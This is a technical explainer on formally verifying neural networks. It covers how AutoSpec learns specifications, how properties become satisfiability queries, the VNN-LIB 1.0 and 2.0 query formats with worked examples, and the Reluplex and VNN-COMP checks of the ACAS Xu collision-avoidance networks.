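AutoSpec, the system from Jin and colleagues, generates both the input boxes and the output limits from examples. Its creators argue that experts write too few specifications, and sometimes wrong ones. AutoSpec works as follows:

- It trains a decision tree on examples with known outputs. The tree repeatedly splits the data by asking whether one input is above or below some value, choosing splits that put examples with similar outputs together.
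- Each final group of examples corresponds to a box of inputs, because every split limits just one input.
- For a numerical output, the limits are the mean of the group's outputs minus and plus one standard deviation. For a label, the specification requires the most common label in the group.
- The system discards specifications whose output range is too wide to be useful. In the experiments, this meant wider than 20% of the full range.

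Jin and colleagues tested the specifications on data that AutoSpec hadn't used to generate them. One task was to predict a mobile network's data speed from its four previous values. Under the human-written rules for this task, a steady rise or fall should continue, and a stable speed should stay about the same.

In the results below, precision is the percentage of examples inside the input boxes whose true output met the output limits. Recall compares these successes with the examples that no box covered, so it falls when the specifications leave out much of the data. F1 combines precision and recall.

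| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rules | 89.62 | 38.86 | 54.22 |
| Uniform grid | 77.60 | 99.48 | 87.19 |
| Clustering | 69.64 | 99.85 | 82.05 |
| AutoSpec | 71.89 | 99.97 | 83.63 |

AutoSpec has a much higher F1 than the human rules because it covers nearly all the data, while they cover about 41%, but its limits are wrong more often. A plain grid, which divides each input into ten equal parts, has an even higher F1 but becomes impractical with many inputs. For example, one task, detecting attacks on a computer network, has 78 inputs, so a grid would need 10^78 boxes. AutoSpec reached a precision of 99.96% on this task, for which the human experts could not write specifications.

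Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec's F1 score was 68% higher than the next best method's, on average over four datasets. Nearly all of this improvement comes from a radio task with 4,096 inputs, where AutoSpec scored 60.36 and clustering scored 16.65. AutoSpec's precision on that task was 43%, so more than half of the correct answers broke the specifications.

In the data-speed task, 28% of the real measurements covered by AutoSpec's boxes fell outside its limits. If a network predicted those measurements perfectly, a verifier would report its correct predictions as counterexamples to the specifications. The one-standard-deviation rule makes some errors of this kind likely, because if the outputs in a group follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie outside the limits calculated from that group.

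AutoSpec also gives each specification a statistical guarantee. With N examples and a permitted failure probability δ, the true accuracy should be no lower than the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ) / 2N). For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.55 percentage points. However, the accuracy is measured over the whole dataset, and examples outside the specification's input box can't count as errors. If a box contains 1% of the examples and half of those break its output limits, the specification's accuracy is still 99.5%. This helps explain why all of AutoSpec's specifications passed the test of this guarantee even on the radio task. The formula also assumes that the specification was chosen before seeing the data, but AutoSpec derives it from the same examples.

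Checking the limits can still reveal real problems. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the data-speed task and checked it against AutoSpec's specifications. They found inputs where the speed had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp drop, and others where it had been falling but the network predicted a rise. An engineer would want to look at these cases whatever the exact limits were.

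A more basic objection is that limits learned from data reflect only what the data contains. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce wrong specifications, and that the specifications may become invalid if conditions change. The decision tree worsens this problem because its outermost boxes extend indefinitely into regions with no examples.

Suppose AutoSpec learned limits for the small network's second output, y2 = x, from inputs between 0 and 1 only. One of its boxes might contain every x below 0.1, with output limits of roughly 0.02 and 0.08 based on the examples between 0 and 0.1. At x = −0.8, the network correctly outputs −0.8, but this violates the specification. Learned limits can also be too loose. If the recorded system sometimes behaved badly, the limits may allow that behaviour, and a verifier could then prove that a network with the same fault meets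 them.

Jin and colleagues used the same data for training and for specifications in their verification experiment, which makes such faults harder to notice. If a dangerous situation is missing from the data, the network has no chance to learn the right response, and the specifications don't define it. Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, partly to discover missing requirements, but Cofer notes that tests can easily reach 100% coverage of a neural network without revealing missing requirements or insufficient data.

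## How does a property become a satisfiability query?

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so the property has to become a description of one. Suppose the small network's first output must never exceed 1.5. Three steps turn this requirement into a query:

1. State the property: for every x in [−1, 1], y1 ≤ 1.5.
2. Negate it: for some x in [−1, 1], y1 > 1.5.
3. Ask a verifier to find such an x.

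The answer is UNSAT, because y1 never exceeds 1. Negating the property changes "for every" to "for some" and reverses the condition on the output, but does not change the input region. Reversing the input condition as well would move the search outside [−1, 1], where the property does not apply.

### How many queries does a property need?

Negation also swaps "and" with "or". If two conditions must both hold, a violation only has to break one of them. Suppose the small network's outputs must stay in the box 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.5 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1. A violation is then any output with

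y1 < 0 or y1 > 1.5 or y2 < −1 or y2 > 1

With m outputs, the negated box consists of up to 2m inequalities joined by "or". A verifier that accepts only "and" needs a separate query for each inequality, so proving a box safe can take 2m queries. The property holds if all the queries return UNSAT. If one returns SAT, the input it returns is a counterexample to the whole box, so the verifier can skip the rest.

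For an unsafe box, the property is that the output is never inside. Negating "never inside" gives "inside for some input", so the earlier unsafe box becomes

y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≤ 0.2 and y2 ≥ 0.5 and y2 ≤ 1

These four inequalities fit in one query because a single input has to satisfy them all.

More complicated properties can produce many more queries. Suppose an output is acceptable if it lies in either of two boxes. A violation must be outside both, so it must break at least one limit of each. With two outputs there are four ways to leave each box, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. With k boxes and m outputs there are up to (2m)^k. Some combinations are contradictory, such as y1 < 0 together with y1 > 3, and a program can discard them. *Verifying a specification*, part of the manual for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, warns that an "and" inside a "for every" statement is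 likely to increase the number of queries.

### Writing a ReLU as constraints

A general-purpose solver knows nothing about neural networks, so the query has to include the network's own equations. For the requirement on y1, the full list is:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

y1 = h1 + h2

y1 > 1.5

Any values of x, h1, h2 and y1 that satisfy every line would give a counterexample. All the lines are linear except the one with the ReLUs. There are three common ways to encode a single node h = ReLU(z), where z is the sum the node receives.

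A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a method for a particular kind of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. For this kind of solver, a ReLU can be an if-then-else expression: if z ≥ 0 then h = z, else h = 0. This is the same as

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. The small network has two ReLUs, so the solver has at most four cases to consider:

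| h1 | h2 | What this means for x | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x = 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x > 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x < 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Impossible | None |

None of the cases allows y1 > 1.5, so the query is UNSAT. But Katz and colleagues point out that n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it can produce up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. They found this encoding practical only for very small networks.

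Mixed-integer programming solvers accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU for one of these, we can introduce two variables, a and b, that can each be only 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

a + b = 1

z ≤ h ≤ z + M × b

0 ≤ h ≤ M × a

If a = 1 and b = 0, the second line forces h to equal z, and the third requires h to be at least 0, so the ReLU is active. If a = 0 and b = 1, the third line forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. Since b is always 1 − a, one variable is enough, but having both makes the two cases easier to see. These solvers usually don't accept strict inequalities such as y1 > 1.5, so the user can instead maximize y1 and compare the result, 1, with 1.5.

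M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take. For the small network, M = 1 is enough. With M = 0.5, the constraints would exclude every x above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the query "y1 > 0.7" would return UNSAT even though x = 0.8 is a counterexample. A very large M is safe in principle, but it makes the query harder to solve. This is because the solver starts by letting a and b be fractions, and a large M then puts almost no limit on h.

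The third encoding uses a solver that has ReLU built in. Katz and colleagues added a predicate, ReLU(z, h), which is true exactly when h = max(0, z). Each hidden node gets two variables, one for the sum arriving from the previous layer and one for the value the node passes on. The query is then a list of linear constraints and ReLU statements that must all hold, with no "or". Each ReLU still has two cases, but the solver can put off choosing between them, and in the team's experiments it often didn't have to choose.

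### Folding a formula into one number

An added output layer can turn a single linear inequality into a limit on one number. With a few more ReLUs, the same approach works for any combination of linear inequalities, because ReLUs can compute the larger or smaller of two numbers:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

For example, if a = 5 and b = 3, then ReLU(a − b) = 2, and the minimum is 5 − 2 = 3.

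To use this, we give each inequality a margin, which is the amount by which the outputs satisfy it. A negative margin means that they violate it. An "and" becomes a minimum, since all the margins are at least zero exactly when the smallest is. An "or" becomes a maximum. The box 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.5, −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1 has four margins, so the new output is

s = min(y1, 1.5 − y1, y2 + 1, 1 − y2)

The property holds if s is never negative, so the query is whether some x gives s < 0. At x = 0.5, the margins are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so s = 0.5. At x = 1, s is 0 because y2 is exactly at its upper limit. One query replaces four, but the network needs at least three more ReLUs. A network built strictly from layers needs others too, because each layer applies ReLU to everything it passes on, so a number a that might be negative has to be represented as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

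Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *DNNV*, a framework that translates properties for 13 different verifiers, use a variation that needs no maximum or minimum. DNNV negates the property, rewrites the result as an "or" of "ands", and makes a separate problem from each "and". For each problem it adds a layer that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying each inequality, and then adds up these amounts. For the unsafe box above, the total is

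t = ReLU(−y1) + ReLU(y1 − 0.2) + ReLU(0.5 − y2) + ReLU(y2 − 1)

No term in t can be negative, so t is zero exactly when the output is inside the box. At x = 0.7, y1 is 0.5 too high and t = 0.5. At x = 0.1, y2 is 0.4 too low and t = 0.4. The smallest value of t over all x in [−1, 1] is 0.3, so no input in that range gives an output inside the box.

DNNV can then give the network two outputs, t and a constant zero, and use a verifier to prove that the first is always greater. This has the same form as robustness with two labels, so a tool that checks only robustness can check other properties too. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, a network that classifies pictures of clothing should score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it labels a picture as a coat. A violation is a picture for which "coat" scores highest and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". These conditions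 are joined by a single "and", so DNNV makes one problem from them.

The team also counted how many existing benchmarks (sets of test problems) each verifier could run. Of 223 potential verifier-benchmark pairs, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. Rewriting the properties accounts for only part of this gain, because DNNV also converts file formats and simplifies networks.

### A query file, line by line

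Most users don't write out the network's equations, because the ONNX file already contains them. The VNN-LIB file only has to give the conditions. In the style of the VNN-LIB 1.0 example from Roy and colleagues, the query for y1 ≤ 1.5 is:

```
; Input region
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))

; Violation
(assert (> Y0 1.5))
```

Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. Each "assert" line adds one condition, and a solution must satisfy all of them. The comparison sign comes first, so (>= X0 -1.0) means X0 ≥ −1. Names that begin with X are inputs and those that begin with Y are outputs, numbered from zero, so X0 is x and Y0 is y1. The file has no condition on Y1, the second output, so it can take any value.

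For the whole box, the last line changes to an "or":

```
(assert (or (< Y0 0.0) (> Y0 1.5)
            (< Y1 -1.0) (> Y1 1.0)))
```

The competition allows an "or" in both the input and the output conditions, so a box property needs only one file, although a verifier may still split the property into four queries internally.

Competition files describe the violation of a property, which is easy to forget because they use the word "assert". *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), which presented version 1.0, could also mislead a reader because it says that the output conditions define the "safe zone(s)". In its example, a network recommends an acceleration for a car with adaptive cruise control, given the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The formula requires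 an acceleration between −3 and 1.

If someone copied those limits into a competition file as they stand, the query would ask whether the network ever recommends an acceleration between −3 and 1. A good network does this all the time, so the verifier would return SAT and report a violation. The correct condition is (or (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)). More dangerously, if a faulty network always recommended an acceleration above 1, the verifier would return UNSAT for the copied file, which counts as a proof in the competition. The limits themselves can also be copied incorrectly. In the same example, the formula has −3 and 1, but the explanatory text gives the range as [−1, 3].

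### What changed in VNN-LIB 2.0

In December 2025, Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version of the format. The paper by Roy and colleagues, which followed in May 2026, lists four faults in version 1.0:

- It had no formal syntax, so developers wrote verifiers that accept incompatible versions of the language.
- It could describe only one network with one input and one output, each of which could be a list or table of numbers.
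- It had no way to state which type of number the verifier should use.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning an exact definition of the mathematical problem that a file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the right question.

Variable naming shows how the first fault arises. Demarchi and colleagues allow two names for the same entry in a table of inputs. In a table with two rows and three columns, the first entry of the second row can be X_1-0, from its row and column, or X_3, from its position in the whole table. Roy and colleagues' example of the old format leaves out the underscore.

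In version 2.0, the query for the small network begins with a line that gives the version number and continues:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

The declaration introduces a network called f and gives the type and shape of its input and output. The shape [1,2] means one row of two numbers, and Y[0,0] is the first number in that row. The user links f to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The names in the query don't have to match those in the file, so engineers can export the network again without rewriting its specifications.

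The type float32 means the 32-bit floating-point numbers that computers commonly use to run networks. Many verifiers treat these as exact real numbers, which can make a proof wrong. Version 2.0 still allows this, but only if the person writing the query declares its numbers as "real" and so accepts the risk.

It was difficult to define exactly what a query means because this depends on the network, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing a semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date by 2026. ONNX also keeps changing. Roy and colleagues list what any network format must provide, including its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. When ONNX changes, only the description of ONNX has to change. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs,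 to make sure its parts are consistent.

Under this definition, a query is satisfiable exactly when some input makes every assertion true. A verifier should interpret the file this way, but a user can still mistakenly assert the safe outputs instead of the violation.

Developers of several verifiers quickly adopted the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that most tools could read most of the 2026 competition's version 2.0 files, and used the old version when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

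### Queries that compare two runs

Some properties compare what a network does on two different inputs. Local robustness fixes one example and lets the other input vary around it, so one copy of the network is enough. In global robustness, both inputs vary. One version of the property is

for every x and x′ in the input region, if |x − x′| ≤ ε then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here ε and δ are the largest allowed differences between the inputs and between the outputs, respectively. For classifiers, researchers need a weaker version. Unless a classifier gives every input the same label, inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together, so no positive ε would work. One solution is to require the same label only where the network is confident.

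In version 2.0, a query can declare a second copy of the network with the phrase "equal-to". The following query checks the small network's first output, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1,1])
  (declare-output B real [1,2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1,1])
  (declare-output D real [1,2]))

(assert (and (>= A[0,0] -1.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
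(assert (and (>= C[0,0] -1.0) (<= C[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- A[0,0] C[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- C[0,0] A[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 0.1))
```

The first two assertions keep both inputs in [−1, 1], and the next two keep them within 0.1 of each other. The last one requires the first copy's y1 to be more than 0.1 above the second's. The opposite case doesn't need a separate check, because swapping the two inputs turns it into this one. The query is UNSAT, since |x| can't change by more than x does.

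To prove this, a verifier has to use the fact that the two copies have the same weights and nearly the same input. With only separate limits on the copies, each y1 could be anywhere in [0, 1], so the two could differ by 1.

The same two declarations can express monotonicity. The query is whether A can be no greater than C while the first copy's output is greater than the second's. For y2, which equals x, the answer is UNSAT. For y1 it is SAT, and the counterexample is now a pair of inputs, A = −0.8 and C = 0, between which y1 falls from 0.8 to 0.

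Version 1.0 required users to merge the two copies into one ONNX file before asking such a question. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier can then no longer detect that the copies are the same, so it can't reuse results from one for the other. They also object that the merged file is not the one that runs in the final product.

A query can also declare that two networks are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure but possibly different weights. This is useful after retraining a network, or after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Suppose quantisation changed one weight in the small network, so that y1 = h1 + 0.9 × h2. For the same x, the old and new outputs differ by 0.1 × h2. A query for a difference of more than 0.1 would return UNSAT.

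The 2026 competition included two benchmarks on ACAS Xu networks that exist only in the new format, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, with 50 instances each. The competition report doesn't yet describe their properties, but their names match the two uses above. The ACAS Xu networks also suit the second use, because all 45 have the same layers and differ only in their weights.

These comparisons take more computation to check because two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs instead of 300, which squares the number of possible cases.

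### From engineering units to network inputs

Engineers think in metres and seconds, but networks usually receive scaled numbers. Suppose a network takes a speed v between 0 and 300 metres per second, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

x = (v − 150) / 150

After scaling, a requirement for speeds of at least 240 applies to x from 0.6 to 1, and the query has to use those numbers. If an engineer forgot the scaling and wrote X0 ≥ 240 in a file that also contains X0 ≤ 1, no input could satisfy both conditions. The verifier would return UNSAT for any network, which would look like a proof but give no information about the network.

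Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how the Vehicle language handles this translation. They distinguish user variables, such as v, from network variables, such as x, and call the distance between them the "embedding gap". In Vehicle, an engineer defines the scaling once and writes the requirement in ordinary units, roughly like this:

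```
forall v . 240 <= v and v <= 300 =>
  f [ normalise v ] ! 0 <= 1.5
```

The arrow means "implies", and "! 0" selects the first output. Vehicle negates the property, divides it into queries and replaces v with an expression in x. The replacement is easy with one variable, since v = 150x + 150.

It's harder when the inputs mix several user variables. In an example from the paper, the user variables are a0 and a1, but the network receives their sum and their difference:

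x0 = a0 + a1, x1 = a0 − a1

VNN-LIB has no place for extra variables such as a0 and a1, so the compiler has to solve the equations for them:

a0 = 0.5 × (x0 + x1), a1 = 0.5 × (x0 − x1)

The conditions a0 > 0 and a1 > 0 then become x0 + x1 > 0 and x0 − x1 > 0. Each new condition involves two variables instead of one, so a box in the engineer's variables may not be a box in the network's.

Solving such equations one number at a time is slow, and for a small image with 784 pixels the standard method can take about 784³ (480 million) steps. Vehicle first tries to replace a whole list or table at once, which works when, for example, the image goes straight into the network. In tests with up to 6,000 inputs, the time to write the queries grew in proportion to the number of inputs. When Daggitt and colleagues turned this shortcut off, robustness specifications quickly became impractical to compile.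 Vehicle turned the ten standard ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

After a verifier answers the queries, Vehicle combines the results into one answer for the original property. If there is a counterexample, Vehicle reports the values of the user variables, so the engineer sees a speed rather than a scaled number. It also records a fingerprint of each network file, so a later check can detect whether the network has changed since the proof.

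Not every property can become a satisfiability query. For example, "for every y in [−1, 1], some x gives y2 = y" is true for the small network, but its negation, "for some y, every x gives a different y2", still contains "every". Confirming that a particular y works would therefore require checking every x. Vehicle rejects properties that mix "for every" and "for some" like this. According to its manual, it also doesn't allow user variables to be multiplied together, although the method in the paper could allow this with a more powerful equation solver.

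An error in the translation could also make a proof meaningless. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each part of their method preserves the meaning of the property, but they leave a full formal proof of this to future work.

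## What was checked on the ACAS Xu networks, and what was found?

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 small neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu. They checked ten properties. One is box-like because it puts an upper limit on a single score, and the other nine compare scores with one another. Developers of verifiers still test their tools on these networks and properties, and VNN-COMP 2026 included them again. We can therefore compare two sets of results from mostly the same checks, nine years apart.

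### The lookup table and the networks

Large commercial aircraft have to carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The designers of a newer system, ACAS X, treat an encounter between two aircraft as an optimisation problem under uncertainty, and look for alerts that make a collision less likely without causing too many false alarms. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it gives advice on turning left or right.

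Most development of ACAS Xu has used a lookup table that gives the advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table needs over 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones. Together these have about 600,000 weights and biases, or about 13,000 each, and need less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues say the networks sometimes outperform the table because their scores vary continuously, while the table has separate entries.

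Splitting one network into 45 reduced the time needed to look up the advice. According to Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, the developers did this because of hardware constraints, but it also happened to make verification easier because each network is smaller.

These networks are a research prototype, as noted in the title of Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. If a verifier finds a violation in one of them, that is a fault in the prototype, and the lookup table may not share it.

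Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five of them are inputs to every network. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, lists their ranges in a worked example:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to our aircraft's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to our aircraft's heading | −π to π radians |
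| v_own | Speed of our aircraft | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Angles increase counterclockwise, so a positive θ means that the intruder is on the left.

The other two quantities determine which network to use. One is the previous advice, which can be clear-of-conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The other is τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, for which the developers chose nine values: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. There is one network for each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Katz and colleagues write N_{x,y} for the network with the x-th previous advice and the y-th value of τ, in the orders listed above. For example, N_{1,9} is the network for a previous advice of clear-of-conflict and a τ of 100 seconds.

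The file names use the same two numbers in the same order. MathWorks describes them the other way round, with τ first, although its own example has the correct order. Anyone who followed the description could easily check a property on the wrong network.

Each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs. Its five outputs are scores for the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. "Clear-of-conflict" means that the aircraft can stay on its course. "Weak" turns are at 1.5 degrees per second and "strong" turns at 3 degrees per second. The second part of the MathWorks example reverses the signs of the scores, so the highest score determines the advice, and a property that requires the "minimal" score in the original paper requires the "maximum" score in that part.

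### The ten properties

The table below summarises the properties. "COC" means clear-of-conflict, and the last column gives the number of queries needed for each network if a query can contain "and" but not "or".

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks in 2017 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than us | COC score is at most 1,500 | All 45 | 1 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC score is not the highest | 36, with previous advice other than COC | 1 |
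| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, flying towards us | COC score is not the lowest | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | Same distance and direction, flying away more slowly than us | COC score is not the lowest | 42 | 1 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right has the lowest score | N_{1,1} | 4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead of us | COC has the lowest score | N_{1,1} | 8 |
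| 7 | Any position, direction and speed | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | N_{1,9} | 2 |
| 8 | Intruder behind us to the right, flying nearly the same way | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N_{2,9} | 16 |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, ahead to the right, both aircraft slow | Strong left has the lowest score | N_{3,3} | 4 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to the left or behind | COC has the lowest score | N_{4,5} | 4 |

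Only property 1 is box-like. Properties 2, 3 and 4 each rule out one position for clear-of-conflict in the ranking, so the unwanted outputs for each property form a polytope and can be expressed in one query.

Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require a particular advice to win. Checking this takes four queries, one for each of the other scores that could beat it. Property 6 needs eight because its input region consists of two boxes. The intruder can be anywhere except within 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) of straight ahead, so θ lies either between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7. The property also allows distances up to 62,000 feet, slightly beyond the networks' stated range.

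Property 7 rules out two winners, which takes one query for each. Property 8 allows only two winners, clear-of-conflict and weak left, so a violation needs a score below clear-of-conflict and a score below weak left. With four candidates for each, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. A person could reduce these to three, because in any violation one of the other three scores must be lower than both. The last column of the table adds up to 42, which matches the number of queries Vehicle generated for these ten properties.

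Some of the situations are extreme. In property 3, both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In property 4, our aircraft would catch up with the intruder in about three to nine seconds.

### Property 1 from start to finish

Property 1 covers a very slow intruder far from a very fast aircraft. The written specification has three limits:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second, v_int ≤ 60 feet per second

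The other limits are the ends of the input ranges, and both angles can take any value. The clear-of-conflict score must be at most 1,500. Katz and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1,500.

The networks take scaled inputs, so a query needs scaled limits. *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (Alberti, 2021) gives the scaled limits in a file for CAISAR, a platform for verifying neural networks. The CAISAR manual gives the property with the original limit of 1,500. According to a later edit to the manual, in Frama-C's code repository, some numbers differ from the written specification because they are adapted from the property files of Marabou, another verifier by members of the Reluplex team.

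Alberti's limits are enough to work out the scaling. A distance of 55,947.691 feet becomes 0.6, and 60,760 feet becomes 0.6798577687. The difference is 4,812.309 feet before scaling and 0.0798577687 after it, so one scaled unit is 60,261 feet. Zero on the new scale then has to be at 19,791.091 feet. To check this with the lower limit:

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6

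The same method gives the scaling for the other inputs:

| Input | Original limits | Scaling | Scaled limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.6798577687 |
| θ | −π to π | θ / 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | −π to π | ψ / 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 1,145 to 1,200 | (v_own − 650) / 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 0 to 60 | (v_int − 600) / 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

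Someone probably chose the limits as round numbers on the network's scale and then converted them to feet, which would explain the strange figure of 55,947.691 feet. After scaling, that limit is exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits are exactly 0.45 and −0.45.

Negating the property turns it into a search for an input in this box with a clear-of-conflict score above 1,500. In the style of VNN-LIB 1.0, the query is:

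```
(assert (>= X0 0.6))
(assert (<= X0 0.6798577687))
(assert (>= X1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X1 0.5))
(assert (>= X2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X2 0.5))
(assert (>= X3 0.45))
(assert (<= X3 0.5))
(assert (>= X4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X4 -0.45))

; Violation
(assert (> Y0 T))
```

T is the scaled value of 1,500. The competition's networks scale their outputs as well as their inputs, so writing 1500 in the file's last line would refer to a different score. A verifier has to answer this query separately for each of the 45 networks.

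Even 45 proofs would cover only a small part of what the networks do. The box covers about 8% of the range of distances and 5% of each range of speeds, so it fills about one five-thousandth of the input region. The property also doesn't require the network to advise clear-of-conflict. A clear-of-conflict score of 1,400 would be within the limit, but the network would still advise strong left if that scored 1,300.

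### The 2017 results

The table gives the 2017 results and the time spent on the networks that Reluplex settled. The last two columns are from VNN-COMP 2026.

| Property | Held, 2017 | Violated, 2017 | Timed out, 2017 | Time in seconds, 2017 | Held, 2026 | Violated, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 394,517 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 82,882 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 28,156 | 42 | 3 |
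| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 12,475 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19,355 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 180,288 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40,102 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99,634 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19,944 | 1 | 0 |

The times add up to about ten days. Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, or more than four and a half days, to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of 2.7 hours per network. It split the problem into cases over 1.5 million times. It ran out of time on the other four networks, so in 2017 nobody knew whether they met the limit.

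Property 1 has the simplest output condition of the ten, but it took much longer to check per network than properties 3 and 4, which averaged 11 and 5 minutes. This is probably because its input region is larger. In property 1, the intruder can be in any direction and fly in any direction, while in properties 3 and 4 it is in a small area straight ahead with an almost fixed heading.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks. In each of these, clear-of-conflict gets the worst score for at least one distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues later decided that this was acceptable, explaining that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so if the aircraft was already turning, the network may advise something other than clear-of-conflict even when the intruder is far away.

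This explains why clear-of-conflict might not get the best score, but it doesn't fully explain why it should get the worst. It also can't explain some of the violations found since. In 2026, five of the nine networks whose previous advice was clear-of-conflict were found to violate property 2 too, although a bias towards repeating that advice should have given it a good score.

Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region, and their results show that a limit on one score is weak evidence about the ranking. In that region, the clear-of-conflict score stays at or below 1,500 on all 45 networks, but on 39 of them it is sometimes the highest of the five.

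Checking property 8 revealed a fault that the researchers did want to fix. The property covers cases where the previous advice was weak left and the aircraft will remain separated in height for another 100 seconds. The network should then advise either weak left again or clear-of-conflict. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network does neither, and its advice differs from the lookup table's. The team had already seen this kind of mismatch in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining the network.

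Reluplex couldn't determine whether N_{1,9} satisfies property 7, which is that the network never advises a strong turn. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the network itself and the large input region, which includes every position, direction and speed.

The team also ran a simpler test, with limits on one output, to compare Reluplex with general-purpose solvers. They wrote eight queries on two of the networks, each asking whether a particular score could reach a given value, and the answer was always SAT. With a four-hour limit per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the eight, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, which handles mixed-integer problems, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast when it didn't have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at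 most 93 seconds on any query.

### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network. They picked five inputs arbitrarily and asked whether the winning advice could change if every input number moved by at most δ. They tried five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Point | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Robust for δ = 0.025, but not for δ = 0.05 |
| 2 | Robust for every δ tested |
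| 3 | Robust for every δ tested |
| 4 | Robust up to some δ between 0.025 and 0.05 |
| 5 | Robust for every δ tested |

These values of δ make sense only for scaled inputs, since a tenth of a foot would be a trivial change in distance. Under the scaling above, δ = 0.1 allows the distance to change by about 6,000 feet, each angle by 36 degrees, and the two speeds by 110 and 120 feet per second. For δ = 0.025, the changes are a quarter as large.

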